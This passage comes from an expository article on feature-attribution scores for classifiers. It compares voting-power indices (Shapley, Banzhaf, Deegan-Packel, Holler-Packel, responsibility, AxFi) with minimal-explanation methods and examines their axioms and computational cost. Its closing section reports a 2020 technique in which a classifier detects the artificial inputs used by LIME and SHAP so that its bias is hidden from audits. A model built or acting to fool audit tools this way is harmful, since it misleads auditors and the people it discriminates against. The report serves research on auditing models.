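| {1, 2} | 1 | 1/6 |
| {1, 3} | 4 | 4/6 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 2/6 |

The Shapley version of AxFi therefore gives features 1, 2 and 3 scores of 5/6, 1/2 and 1. The AXps of this decision are the same three pairs, so every index on the sufficiency game gives all three features equal scores. AxFi scores them differently because more of the altered inputs involve feature 3.

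That extra detail depends partly on how a developer records the data. Splitting one value of a feature into two finer ones can double the number of adversarial examples without changing how the model treats anyone. The implementation uses proportions instead of raw counts, but it still measures what share of the recorded combinations change the class, not how likely those combinations are.

When every feature is yes/no, a CXp has exactly one adversarial example, the input with all of the CXp's features switched, so the weights have no effect. The scorecard's seven CXps give A 0.286, B 0.214, and C, D and E 0.167 each. The value function still distinguishes between insufficient sets. AC shares a feature with six of the seven CXps and is worth 6/7, while D alone shares a feature with three and is worth 3/7.

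AxFi also passes the tests that SHAP fails. An irrelevant feature scores zero because it is in no CXp. A relevant feature is in at least one CXp, and its score is always positive because this game has no negative contributions to cancel the positive ones.

### What is lost when the game is not simple

Deegan-Packel, Holler-Packel and the responsibility index need a list of minimal winning coalitions. The expected-output game has no winning coalitions until someone chooses a threshold, and even then the list may not determine which sets win. In the "or" example, suppose a set wins if the expected output is at least 3/4. The empty set wins and is therefore the only minimal winning coalition, but {2} contains it and loses. In such a game, an analyst also can't test whether a set is minimal by removing one member at a time.

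The same trouble arises in databases when a query contains a "not". In *Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2026) ask whether any recipe in a small database uses fish but no meat. Matelote meunière does, while matelote pochouse uses both, so only the meunière makes the answer yes. Yet the single fact "pochouse uses fish" also satisfies the query on its own. It is therefore a minimal set that makes the query true, although it has nothing to do with the actual answer.

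They offer two repairs. The first counts absences as facts, so the explanation becomes "meunière uses fish and does not use meat". The second uses only stored facts, and a set qualifies only if the match it provides still holds in the full database. The sufficiency game includes something like the first repair, because an analyst can fix a feature at "no" as well as at "yes".

Shapley and Banzhaf values can be computed without winning coalitions, but in games that aren't monotone, a feature's gains and losses can cancel. Naudot and colleagues give a three-feature game in which {1} and {2, 3} are worth 1 and every other set is worth 0. Feature 1 adds 1 when it arrives first and subtracts 1 when it arrives last, which are equally likely. Feature 2 adds 1 when it joins {3} and subtracts 1 when it joins {1}. Feature 3 likewise adds 1 when it joins {2} and subtracts 1 when it joins {1}. All the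 Shapley and Banzhaf values are zero.

SHAP can give a score of zero to features that affect a model's output. Suppose a model of two yes/no features outputs 1 if both are on, 0 if exactly one is on, and 3 if neither is. The average output is 1, the same as the output when both are on, so the SHAP scores for that input must add up to zero. By symmetry, both are zero, even though switching off either feature changes the output. The sufficiency game gives each feature 1/2, and using the probability of keeping the exact output as the value function gives each 3/8.

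Naudot and colleagues call the missing guarantee *success*. It requires at least one player to have a non-zero score unless every coalition is worth zero. A second principle, *counterfactuality*, requires a player's score to be positive if removing that player from the full set lowers the value, negative if removal raises it, and zero if removal makes no difference. Only the leave-one-out rule satisfies a stricter version, which requires the score to equal the leave-one-out difference.

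They prove that the Shapley and Banzhaf values satisfy success in every monotone game. For counterfactuality, they assume the game is strictly monotone, meaning each added feature raises the value. A sufficiency game with two or more features cannot meet that condition, because its value can rise only once, from 0 to 1. On the scorecard, removing A from the full set changes nothing, so counterfactuality would require A to score zero, the same result that made leave-one-out scores unhelpful. A's Shapley-Shubik score is 0.45.

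The counting game satisfies counterfactuality but is not strictly monotone. In this game, a feature's leave-one-out difference equals its Holler-Packel count, and its Shapley value equals its Deegan-Packel sum. Both values are positive for relevant features and zero for all others.

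## Whether the reasons for each index hold for features

Scholars first defended the four indices with accounts of how voters behave. Unlike voters, features don't want things, make deals or exclude each other from deals. An argument for an index therefore applies to classifiers only if each of its premises about voters has a counterpart that is true of features.

### Influence and prizes

Felsenthal and Machover sort the arguments by whether they treat power as *influence* over the outcome or as an expected share of a fixed *prize*. In a 1998 paper with William Zwicker, they named the two notions I-power and P-power.

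The Banzhaf index measures influence, while Deegan-Packel measures a share of a prize. Shapley and Shubik also began with a prize, and Shapley later wrote that in a vote "the acquisition of power is the payoff". Their index can still count as a measure of influence, because Straffin's two-step draw gives the same values without a payoff. Felsenthal and Machover call Holler-Packel a hybrid because it uses Deegan and Packel's prize but gives the whole prize to every member of the coalition.

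The idea of power as influence applies to features with little change, because holding a feature at its actual value can secure a decision, much as a vote can. Power as a share of a prize is harder to apply because no feature receives anything.

The prize account is hard to apply even to some voters, because it assumes that they bargain and reach binding agreements beforehand. Felsenthal and Machover point out that this assumption makes no sense in a secret ballot, although people voting in secret still have power. They add that games in which two separate coalitions can both win are of no use in bargaining theory. The loan example is such a game, and the credit score and the bank balance would each be assigned the entire prize.

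### Shapley: parts that add up

The prize argument for the Shapley value assumes that there is a fixed total, that the players divide all of it, and that each share should reflect what the player adds. A model that outputs a quantity at least has a total, which for SHAP is the prediction minus the average prediction. But nobody collects this total, so there has to be some other reason to divide all of it. The usual reason is that an explanation should account for the whole output. Naudot and colleagues describe this requirement, called efficiency, as features sharing the burden of explanation.

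This is most convincing when the model itself is a sum. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that in a linear model with independent features, each feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. If a model adds 3 points for each year in a job, an applicant with eight years, compared with an average of five, gets 9 points for employment. But the feature adds 9 to every set it joins, so its Banzhaf value is also 9. Both sets of scores add up, so the linear case gives no reason to prefer Shapley.

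The two can differ once features interact, and it is then less obvious that the scores should add up to a fixed total. *Feature Importance* (2023) states that there is no clear reason to expect importance to be additive when there are interactions. For the lender who requires both a job and a guarantor, the Shapley-Shubik index gives each feature 1/2. An applicant might conclude that losing the job would mean losing half of something, but it would mean losing the whole loan. Each 1/2 is a share of a joint effect, and neither feature produces any of that effect on its own.

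Kumar and colleagues give a sharper example, a model that multiplies independent features that each average zero. The expected output stays at zero until every feature is fixed, so the Shapley value splits the output equally. With inputs of 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each feature gets 5, even though one input is ten times the other. They take this as evidence that Shapley values are uninformative for models that are not sums. But the two features are interchangeable in this game, so symmetry alone requires equal scores, and Banzhaf also gives 5 to each. The example is a better argument against using average output as the value function than against efficiency.

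Defenders of efficiency can answer that Shapley values explain why an output differs from the average, so they should add up to that difference. Kumar and colleagues set out this reading themselves, but object that the average may be an outcome nobody could receive. When half of applicants meet each condition on the scorecard, the average output is 13/32, but the lender only approves or refuses.

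An analyst can avoid this by comparing the applicant with a particular person. If that person meets none of the scorecard's conditions, the resulting game is the sufficiency game, and the total of 1 is the difference between approval and refusal. This comparison provides the best case for efficiency in a yes/no decision.

If the worst value of one feature depends on the values of others, the model has no such reference person. The total of 1 then means only that the full set of features is sufficient and the empty set is not.

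*Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) uses toy counterexamples to argue that the axioms can work against choosing the best features to keep. Suppose two features carry the same information, so that either one or both together add 0.6 to a model's performance, while a third always adds 0.25. The Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.25. Keeping the two highest-scoring features gives 0.6, but replacing one of them with the third gives 0.85.

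The reply is that choosing a set of features and dividing credit among them are separate tasks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) finds that methods for selecting features have counterparts of symmetry and the null player axiom, but apparently none of efficiency or additivity. The way to find the best pair of features is to compare pairs. This reply seems right to the extent that nobody uses the scores to select features, but people often want to use them that way.

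Kumar and colleagues also warn against treating the scores as advice. In their example, a model returns 2 − (x − 1)², and the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the feature's Shapley value is +2. The positive score might lead that person to raise x, but this would lower the output, which is already at its maximum. The other indices don't show which way to change a feature either.

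### Banzhaf: what the coin toss decides

The argument for the Banzhaf index depends on voters acting independently, on each being equally likely to vote yes or no, and on defining power as the chance of being critical. Penrose defended the even odds in 1952 by arguing that nobody can easily predict a representative's future decisions. This defence does not apply to features, because the applicant's feature values are already on the form.

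When the Banzhaf index is applied to features, a coin toss for each feature decides whether an analyst holds its value fixed, or whether a person knows it. Suppose a person has the scorecard and, for each of B, C, D and E, has an independent one-half chance of knowing whether the applicant meets it. The chance that learning about A lets this person deduce the approval is 11/16, which is A's Banzhaf score.

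The audience then determines whether even odds are realistic. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado, 2025) defines a wider family of indices in which each feature has its own probability of being in the set. If people know A with probability 0.9 because it is on every form, B's score rises from 0.31 to 0.46 and C's from 0.19 to 0.24, while A's does not change. The assumption that people learn each feature independently can also fail, since one payslip reveals both a salary and an employer.

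One objection to the Shapley-Shubik index is weaker for features than for voters. Felsenthal and Machover objected that giving all voters a common probability p treats them as clones. With features, p can represent how much of the application a person has seen. That is a fact about the person, so p need not differ between features. An analyst who has no idea how much the audience knows therefore has a reason to use Shapley-Shubik that doesn't involve prizes or efficiency. Naudot and colleagues likewise treat the weights of both indices as assumptions about which coalitions are likely or relevant.

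Kumar and colleagues question averaging over so many sets. They argue that people explain events selectively, so an average over every possible contrast may not be a sensible summary. This objection applies to both indices. If the audience cares about one contrast, the analyst should report it instead of the average.

### Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel: why only minimal sets

Felsenthal and Machover find no remotely convincing argument for two of Deegan and Packel's premises, that all minimal winning coalitions are equally likely and that the members of each share the prize equally. But Riker does give an argument for counting only minimal coalitions, which is that voters will not share the prize with partners they don't need to win.

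Features have no motive to keep a set minimal. A, B and C together secure the approval as well as A and B do, and adding C takes nothing away from A or B. The case for counting only minimal sets has to rest on the needs of people who read explanations. Telling an applicant "you qualified because of A, B and C" suggests that C was needed, when A and B were enough.

This is a good reason to give C no credit for ABC, but Banzhaf gives it none either. The reason does not explain why A and B should lose credit for a set in which both are critical. AXps also repeat each other, so the objection that ABC only repeats the reason given by AB, and would inflate the scores if counted, applies to them too. For an applicant who meets all nine conditions, the single rule "at least six of nine" produces 84 AXps.

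The stronger argument is practical. Biradar and colleagues point out that a full list of AXps can be too long to understand. Dividing a feature's Holler-Packel score by the number of AXps summarizes the list as one number for that feature, the chance that an AXp picked at random contains it. Treating all AXps as equally likely is then a rule for sampling from the list, and it needs no theory of how coalitions form.

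Holler's full credit for each member also suits features better than Deegan-Packel's equal split, because mentioning C in an explanation takes nothing away from A. Felsenthal and Machover criticise a similar split in the Johnston index. That index arose after a critic complained that the Banzhaf count gave a whole point to every party able to bring down a coalition. Johnston divided the point among those parties, although Banzhaf's points were never a payoff. Deegan-Packel's split would make sense for features only if there were something scarce to divide, and a reader's attention is perhaps the best candidate.

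Evidence about readers gives some support to counting AXps. Kumar and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's example of beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. Lipton argued that people prefer to cite the temperature, which is necessary, even when they know which mutation was present. For a beetle with both mutations, temperature is in both AXps and each mutation is in only one. Temperature therefore has a proportion of 1, which always means that a feature is necessary. Temperature also has the highest Banzhaf score (3/4) and Shapley-Shubik score (2/3), but those values don't show that it is necessary.

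Kumar and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment in which people predicted a model's output better when the model was transparent and had few features. However, they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. The experiment predates formal feature attribution, so it is only indirect evidence about AXps.

### Duplicate columns

Redundant features test these arguments because a minimal explanation never contains two copies of the same fact. Suppose the lender's data records condition D in two columns that always agree, and the analyst considers only inputs where they agree. Fixing one column then fixes the other. The number of AXps rises from five to eight, because each of the three that contain D now has a second version that uses the other column.

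| Score | A | B | C, E (each) | D, before and then per column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.450 → 0.450 | 0.200 → 0.183 | 0.117 → 0.133 | 0.117 → 0.050 |
| Banzhaf | 0.688 → 0.719 | 0.313 → 0.281 | 0.188 → 0.219 | 0.188 → 0.094 |
| Deegan-Packel, raw sum | 1.5 → 2.167 | 0.75 → 1 | 0.917 → 1.5 | 0.917 → 0.917 |
| Holler-Packel, raw count | 4 → 6 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 5 | 3 → 3 |
| Responsibility index | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.333 → 0.333 | 0.333 → 0.333 |

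D used to tie with C and E. Each of its two columns now ranks below them on every score except the responsibility index, although the lender treats applicants the same way as before. Because an AXp is minimal, it never contains both columns, but the list can include the same reason twice, once with each column. A user would see each column in 37.5% of the explanations, although 75% of them mention the contract in one column or the other.

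Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for SHAP with conditional averages, which use the correlations between features. Adding an exact copy of a feature generally changes both the original feature's score and the pair's total. They worry about audits for discrimination, where one column might record a protected characteristic and another might be a perfect proxy for it. The audit's result would then depend on whether the auditor included both columns.

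Analysts have several ways to handle copies, and each requires a judgement about the data. The Owen value applies the Shapley formula first between groups and then within them. With the two columns in one group, it gives the pair D's original 0.117 and leaves the other conditions' scores unchanged. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops symmetry on the grounds that the Shapley axioms are too restrictive for explanations. A cause can then receive all the credit and its copy none, but the analyst must know which is the cause. If the model uses only one column, the analyst can also let the columns vary separately, which makes the unused column a null player. This is reasonable for describing the model's mechanics, but it could hide a proxy from an auditor.

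### Whether a decision is more like a vote or a profit

Létoffé and colleagues argue that feature attribution is much closer to measuring voting power than to dividing the gains of an arbitrary game, because what matters is how often a feature is critical. They anticipate the objection that an explanation need not work like a vote, and reply that SHAP's choice of value function has produced unsatisfactory results.

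The analogy between voters and features holds when an explanation concerns which features guarantee a prediction, because the sufficiency game is a simple game. But the faults of SHAP's game don't show that every explanation should concern guarantees. The analogy also doesn't settle which index to use, since voting theorists disagree about whether power means influence over the outcome or a share of a prize. Létoffé and colleagues require that relabelling the classes not change the scores, and that a feature score zero exactly when it is irrelevant. All four indices meet both requirements in the sufficiency game, so the requirements don't narrow the choice.

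A defender of SHAP can say that many models' outputs are not votes. When a model predicts a house price, the difference from the average price is an amount of money, and a user may reasonably ask how it divides among the features. Treating the prediction as a vote requires choosing a tolerance within which prices count as the same, and it discards the amounts.

The defender can also say that SHAP and AXps measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that it would be mystifying if there were an interpretation of the scores that did not mislead decision-makers. Reading the scores as comparisons with an average does not mislead users if they know this is the intended interpretation, but often they don't. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represented, yet relied on it to judge whether a model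 was ready for use. The study supports the critics' worry about SHAP in practice, but gives no reason to expect people to read a Banzhaf score more accurately.

### Which question each index answers

B ranks above C on some scores and below it on others because each score is the answer to a different question. All the answers below are correct for the approved applicant, and the SHAP row is calculated assuming that half of applicants meet each condition.

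| Question | Score to use | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the condition complete a guarantee, if each other condition is known with even odds? | Banzhaf | 31% | 19% |
| How often does it do so if the share of conditions known could be anything from none to all? | Shapley-Shubik | 20% | 12% |
| How much of the 0.594 difference from the average approval rate goes to the condition? | SHAP | 0.100 | 0.074 |
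| What proportion of the minimal reasons include the condition? | Holler-Packel, divided by number of AXps | 40% | 60% |
| How often would someone pick the condition by choosing a minimal reason at random, then one of its members? | Deegan-Packel, divided by number of AXps | 15% | 18% |
| How many conditions are in the shortest minimal reason that includes it? | Responsibility index (one divided by this number) | 2 | 3 |

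## What each score costs to compute

The scorecard has 32 coalitions, few enough to list by hand. A model with 100 features has about 10³⁰, too many to list, so its scores have to be computed another way.

Computing a score involves two separate tasks, one of which is deciding whether a given set of features is sufficient. For a scorecard, this means adding up points. For a decision tree, it means checking whether the fixed features still allow the free ones to reach a leaf with another class. There is no such shortcut for a neural network or for a boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. Researchers instead translate the model into logical constraints and pass them to a solver, a program that either finds values of the free features that change the decision or proves that none exist. The proof can take a very long time. Yu and colleagues list the need for such a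 translation among the limits of their method.

The amount of computation also depends on the number of sets. Finding one AXp takes only one check per feature. The search starts with all features fixed, tries releasing each in turn, and keeps a feature fixed only if releasing it would make the set insufficient. The scores take more computation because they depend on all the swings or all the AXps.

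Computer scientists call a problem easy if some method solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any *NP-hard* problem, and finding one would give polynomial-time methods for many other problems too. The corresponding label for counting problems is *#P-hard*, which computer scientists usually take as even stronger evidence of difficulty.

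### Exact scores for weighted votes

Prasad and Kelly proved in 1990 that computing the Banzhaf index of a weighted voting game is #P-hard, and Deng and Papadimitriou proved the same for Shapley-Shubik in 1994. The difficulty can be seen in a scorecard where one condition is worth one point and every other condition is worth a positive whole number of points. The one-point condition is critical only when the other conditions present total exactly one point less than the threshold. Its raw Banzhaf score is therefore the number of sets of other conditions with that total, and counting such sets is a standard #P-hard problem.

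The Holler-Packel count of this condition is the same number, because a coalition that exactly meets the threshold loses if any member leaves. Even deciding whether the condition has any swings is NP-hard. An analyst can therefore find one AXp of a linear classifier quickly and still be unable to tell whether some minor feature is relevant. All four indices and the responsibility index are positive exactly when a feature is relevant, so deciding whether any one of them is positive is just as hard.

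The argument only works when the points are large numbers. When they are small, many coalitions share the same total, and an analyst can count them in groups. A is critical to any coalition drawn from the scorecard's other four conditions that totals between 16 and 50 points. One such coalition totals 20, three total 30, three total 35, one totals 45 and three total 50, which gives A's 11 swings. An analyst can build these counts by adding one condition at a time, without listing any coalitions, and can compute Shapley-Shubik by also recording the coalitions' sizes. Irwin Mann and Shapley used this kind of count for the United States Electoral College in 1962. The method also works for AXps, since a set that reaches the threshold is minimal if removing the member with the fewest points takes it below.

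Every index is therefore easy to compute for an ordinary scorecard. Logistic regression coefficients, however, have many decimal places, and rounding them can change which sets of features are sufficient. In the radio station example, rounding everything to whole numbers gives stations 1 and 2 a total of 12 when more than 12 is required, so the pair is no longer sufficient and station 4 wrongly becomes relevant.

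### When averages are enough

Barceló and colleagues determined which scores are easy to compute when the value of a set of features is the model's expected output, as in SHAP. They assume that features are independent, that each takes finitely many values, and that the model runs in polynomial time.

Their first result covers every index that weights a coalition only by its size, including Shapley and Banzhaf. With n features, an analyst can compute one feature's score from 2n expected values of the model, each under a different distribution of inputs. If the index gives the empty coalition any weight, a fast method for the scores would also give a fast method for expected values, so the two problems are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. Leave-one-out scores give the empty coalition no weight, and they can be easy to compute even when expected values are not.

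The second result covers the indices in which the other features join the coalition independently of one another, which include Banzhaf but not Shapley. Computing these indices requires only two expected values per feature.

Two expected values are enough to compute a Banzhaf value. Suppose half of applicants meet each condition on the scorecard. A coin toss decides whether the analyst fixes condition B at "met", and if B stays free, it is still met half the time. B is therefore met with probability 3/4, and so are C, D and E. The expected output is 246/256 with A fixed at "met" and 327/512 with A free. The difference, 0.322, is A's Banzhaf value in SHAP's game. The Shapley value averages this difference over every probability of being fixed, not just the coin toss's 1/2. With five features, the difference is a polynomial of degree four in that probability, so determining it takes five points,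 with two expected values for each.

Expected values are easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and some kinds of logical circuit, but hard for logistic regression and for lists of rules that are satisfied when any one rule is met. The results extend to joint effects. On a five-feature model, finding the interaction of two features requires computing 4 expected values under Banzhaf and 12 under an index that weights coalitions by size.

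The results also cover some sufficiency games. The scorecard's sufficiency game is an expected-output game in which free conditions are never met, so the two expected values for A are 12/16 and 1/16, and A's score is the difference, 11/16. This shortcut fails if the worst value of one feature depends on the values of others. The results do not cover Deegan-Packel or Holler-Packel.

A tree's expected output is the sum over its leaves of each leaf's output times the chance of reaching it. This makes Banzhaf simple to compute, whereas a Shapley algorithm must also track how many features on each path are fixed. Karczmarz and colleagues gave a Banzhaf algorithm whose running time grows with the total number of leaves. The running time of the Shapley algorithm they compared it with grows with that number times the square of the trees' depth. Banzhaf's speed advantage is largest for deep trees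 and modest for the shallow ones common in boosted models.

### Sampling and regression

For other models, analysts usually estimate Shapley and Banzhaf values. The basic method draws random coalitions, measures the model's value with and without a feature, and averages the differences. Each pair of measurements helps estimate only one feature's score. Cutting the typical error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples.

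One sample of coalitions can be used to estimate every feature's score. For Banzhaf, a coin toss decides whether each feature joins a coalition, and a feature's estimated score is the average value of the sampled coalitions with it minus the average value of those without it. On the scorecard, the same coalitions yield the scores of all five conditions. But as *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* explains, the error now depends on the size of the values, which are usually much larger than the differences in value between neighbouring coalitions.

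Kernel SHAP, the best-known alternative, uses regression to fit a linear function to the values of sampled coalitions. The regression weights are chosen so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if the sample included every coalition. A similar regression exists for Banzhaf. The estimators paper combines the two approaches. It fits a simple model to the sampled values, computes that model's scores exactly, and uses sampling only to correct for the simple model's errors. The simple model can be a set of trees, because exact scores for trees take little computation.

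With trees, the method's average error for Shapley values was 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, the previous best estimator. For other indices of this type, it was up to 390 times lower than that of the best earlier method. These gains depend on enough samples to fit the trees, and Kernel SHAP does better when there are very few.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the main part of the error takes the same form in sampling and regression methods. It depends on how the method draws coalitions and on the simple model it uses, explicitly or implicitly, to approximate the values. The paper's estimator, EASE, chooses both to minimise this error, and was more accurate than existing methods given the same number of evaluations. The analysis holds when the number of sampled coalitions grows somewhat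 faster than the number of features, which requires far fewer than all 2ⁿ coalitions.

These papers measure computation by the number of times the value function is evaluated, and in a sufficiency game each evaluation may be a slow call to a solver. Sampling also can't establish that a feature is irrelevant. If a lender requires applicants to meet all 101 conditions, every sampled Banzhaf estimate will almost certainly be zero, even though each condition is necessary.

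### Listing AXps with hitting sets

Computing the Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel scores requires listing the AXps. The usual way to do this is MARCO, a method from research on contradictory sets of constraints. MARCO relies on the fact that AXps and CXps are each other's minimal hitting sets.

In each round, the method picks a minimal set of features that hits every AXp found so far and contains no known CXp. It then checks whether changing those features could change the decision. If so, the set is a CXp. If not, the remaining features are sufficient, and releasing them one at a time produces a new AXp. The table shows the method applied to the scorecard, using the smallest available hitting set in each round and trying to release features in alphabetical order.

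| Round | Features free to change | Points still guaranteed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 100 | ABCDE is sufficient and shrinks to the AXp BCDE |
| 2 | B | 80 | ACDE shrinks to the AXp ADE |
| 3 | D | 85 | ABCE shrinks to the AXp ACE |
| 4 | E | 85 | ABCD shrinks to the AXp ACD |
| 5 to 8 | AB, AC, AD, AE in turn | 45, then 50 each | each is a CXp |
| 9 | CD | 70 | ABE shrinks to the AXp AB |
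| 10 to 12 | BCD, BCE, BDE in turn | 50 each | each is a CXp |

After round 12 no new hitting set exists, so both lists are complete. Each round produces one explanation, for a total of five AXps and seven CXps. The AXp list was complete after round 9, but the method could not confirm this until no candidates remained. It can also run with the roles reversed, testing hitting sets of the known CXps for sufficiency and finding new CXps in the process.

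### Stopping early

An analyst who stops after round 4 has four AXps. A, C, D and E each appear in three of them and B appears in one, so the estimated proportions are 0.75 for A, C, D and E and 0.25 for B. The true values are 0.8 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C, D and E. Yu and colleagues approximate formal feature attribution scores in this way.

The method searches for CXps in order to collect AXps. Early on, it has too little information to guess a CXp correctly, and each wrong guess yields an AXp, as the first four rounds on the scorecard show. Each new AXp also shares no features with a set that includes at least one feature from every earlier AXp, so it differs from all of them. A varied sample gives better estimates of the proportions than near-duplicates would.

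They tested this on boosted tree models that classify 100-pixel images, using 15 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the average error, summed over all pixels.

| Images | 10 seconds | 60 seconds | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1 or 3 | 5.74 | 4.97 | 3.37 | 2.67 |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 4.16 | 2.94 | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| Chest X-rays | 5.37 | 3.78 | 2.22 | 1.64 |

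An error of 5.74 is about 0.06 per pixel. The order of the pixels took longer to approach the order given by the exact scores. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement was between 0.49 and 0.58 after ten seconds and between 0.80 and 0.92 after twenty minutes.

Exact scores were infeasible to compute for full-size images of 784 pixels, so the test compared shorter runs with a two-hour run of the same method. Agreement between the runs shows that the scores were converging, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy than a match with exact scores would be. Whether the estimates always converge quickly is an open question.

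Searching for CXps becomes a poor strategy later, when most rounds find more CXps and few new AXps. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, therefore start by searching for CXps and then switch to AXps. The program tracks the last 50 explanations of each kind and switches when the recent AXps are on average at least twice as large as the recent CXps, or when the newest CXp is within one feature of the recent average size. The first rule saves solver time. When CXps are small and AXps are large, the solver finds an example that changes a decision faster than it proves that none exists, and searching for AXps leads to more of the faster calls. Meeting the second condition is a sign that the AXps found so far are varied enough.

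On 75 images and short texts, computing exact scores took an average of 3,255 seconds when the method searched for AXps throughout, 19,312 seconds when it searched for CXps throughout, and 3,510 seconds with the switch. Switching therefore adds little time compared with searching for AXps throughout, and it gives better early estimates on most of the datasets. On news headlines labelled as sarcastic or not, searching for AXps gave better estimates from the beginning. Times varied widely between cases, from about 2 seconds to more than 8 hours with AXps as the target.

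### Many AXps from few CXps

Another approach is to list all the CXps first and calculate the AXp scores from them. Yu, Farr and colleagues prove that this second step is #P-hard even if every CXp has only two members. In that case, we can draw the features as points and each CXp as a line between two of them. The AXps are the minimal sets of points that touch every line, and counting such sets is a known #P-hard problem. The total can't be read directly from a proportion, so the proof uses one feature's proportion in two related drawings to solve for it.

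With a decision tree, an applicant can have far more AXps than CXps. Each leaf with another class gives one candidate CXp, made up of the features on its path whose values the applicant does not share. An applicant therefore never has more CXps than the tree has leaves. For example, a tree might use 40 conditions grouped in 20 pairs. It tests the first condition of each pair in turn and approves the applicant if all 20 are met. At the first unmet one, it tests the other condition in that pair, then approves if that is met and refuses if not. An applicant who meets all 40 conditions has 20 CXps, one for each pair. But an AXp needs one condition from every pair, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, AXps.

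Real trees can have even more AXps. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, found an image of a handwritten digit with 482,185,073,664 AXps. In many such cases, they could still compute how often each feature appears in the AXps by *model counting*, which counts the solutions of a logical formula without listing them. They also proved that, for a tree, finding the features that belong to at least one AXp, or to every AXp, takes polynomial time.

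Probably no method can compute the exact counts quickly on every decision tree. A small tree can encode any graph whose points are conditions. The tree tests the conditions in turn and, at the first unmet one, refuses if any untested condition joined to it is also unmet. Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel are therefore #P-hard on decision trees, and so are Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf in the sufficiency game. SHAP scores for the same trees take polynomial time, so here the choice of game affects computing time far more than the choice of index.

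The responsibility index needs only the shortest AXp for each feature, but it is still hard to compute. The highest responsibility score in a decision is one divided by the size of the shortest AXp overall, and *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) reports that deciding whether a tree has an AXp of at most a given size is NP-hard. An ordinary AXp is easy to find on trees, but if the guarantee is relaxed so that a set need only keep the class with a required probability below 1, finding even one minimal set is NP-hard, according to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026).

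AxFi, which scores features by the altered inputs they rule out, takes polynomial time on decision trees. Huang and colleagues prove this by listing the CXps and counting the altered inputs that belong to each. On the tree with 40 conditions, the calculation involves 20 sets instead of a million. This reduction comes from using CXps, so applying Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel to CXps would produce it too. For boosted trees and logistic regression, counting the altered inputs is hard, so Huang and colleagues estimated the counts from 5,000 sampled inputs per CXp.

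### Where minimal sets are the cheaper choice

For some database queries, counting minimal sets is easier than computing the Shapley value of the yes-or-no game. Bienvenu and colleagues consider a fixed query with a limit on how many facts a minimal support can contain. If the limit is two, a database of 1,000 facts has only 500,500 sets to check, and any score that adds up a simple weight for each minimal support can be computed in polynomial time. The Shapley value of the yes-or-no game can be #P-hard for the same query, because it depends on how the supports overlap.

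The same contrast exists for classifiers. Suppose a lender lists pairs of conditions and approves anyone who meets both conditions in at least one pair. For an applicant who meets every condition, the pairs are the AXps, and a condition's Holler-Packel count is the number of pairs that contain it. Computing the Banzhaf index requires counting the sets of conditions that contain no complete pair, which is #P-hard for arbitrary lists.

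This advantage doesn't extend to classifiers in general. A database can grow while the query stays fixed, which keeps the supports small, but AXps can grow as a model gains features. For example, if approval requires half of all the conditions, the AXps get larger as conditions are added. Bienvenu and colleagues find the same limit in databases, where their scores are usually #P-hard too when the query is for a route of any length between two places. They also sketch a version of their scores for classifiers, as a repair for SHAP, and note that it would take more computation.

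In the table below, "long coefficients" means numbers with too many digits to count coalitions by their totals.

| Score | What must be counted | Easy for | Hard for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley and Banzhaf, expected output | 2n expected values per feature for Shapley, 2 for Banzhaf | linear regression, decision trees | logistic regression, lists of alternative rules |
| Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf, sufficiency | swings, sorted by size for Shapley-Shubik | scorecards with small whole-number points, trees on which each feature has one worst value | linear classifiers with long coefficients, decision trees in general |
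| Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel, AXps | AXps, sorted by size for Deegan-Packel | scorecards with small whole-number points, approvals under a list of alternative sets of required conditions | linear classifiers with long coefficients, decision trees |
| Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel, CXps | CXps, sorted by size for Deegan-Packel | decision trees, scorecards with small whole-number points | linear classifiers with long coefficients, neural networks |
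| Responsibility index, AXps | size of the shortest AXp containing each feature | scorecards with small whole-number points | linear classifiers with long coefficients, decision trees |
| AxFi | CXps and the altered inputs in each | decision trees | boosted trees, logistic regression |

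## Results on trained models

Most experiments on trained models compare a score based on AXps or CXps with SHAP or LIME. They change both the game and the index, so a difference in the results may come from either.

### Classifiers built to hide bias

In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a developer could make a discriminatory classifier look harmless. LIME and SHAP query a model with altered versions of an input, many of which do not resemble real people. The developer trains a detector to recognise these artificial inputs. A biased model uses a sensitive feature such as race to decide any case the detector classes as real, and a second model uses innocuous features to decide the rest. The explanations therefore mostly reflect the second model, even though the biased model decides most real people's cases.

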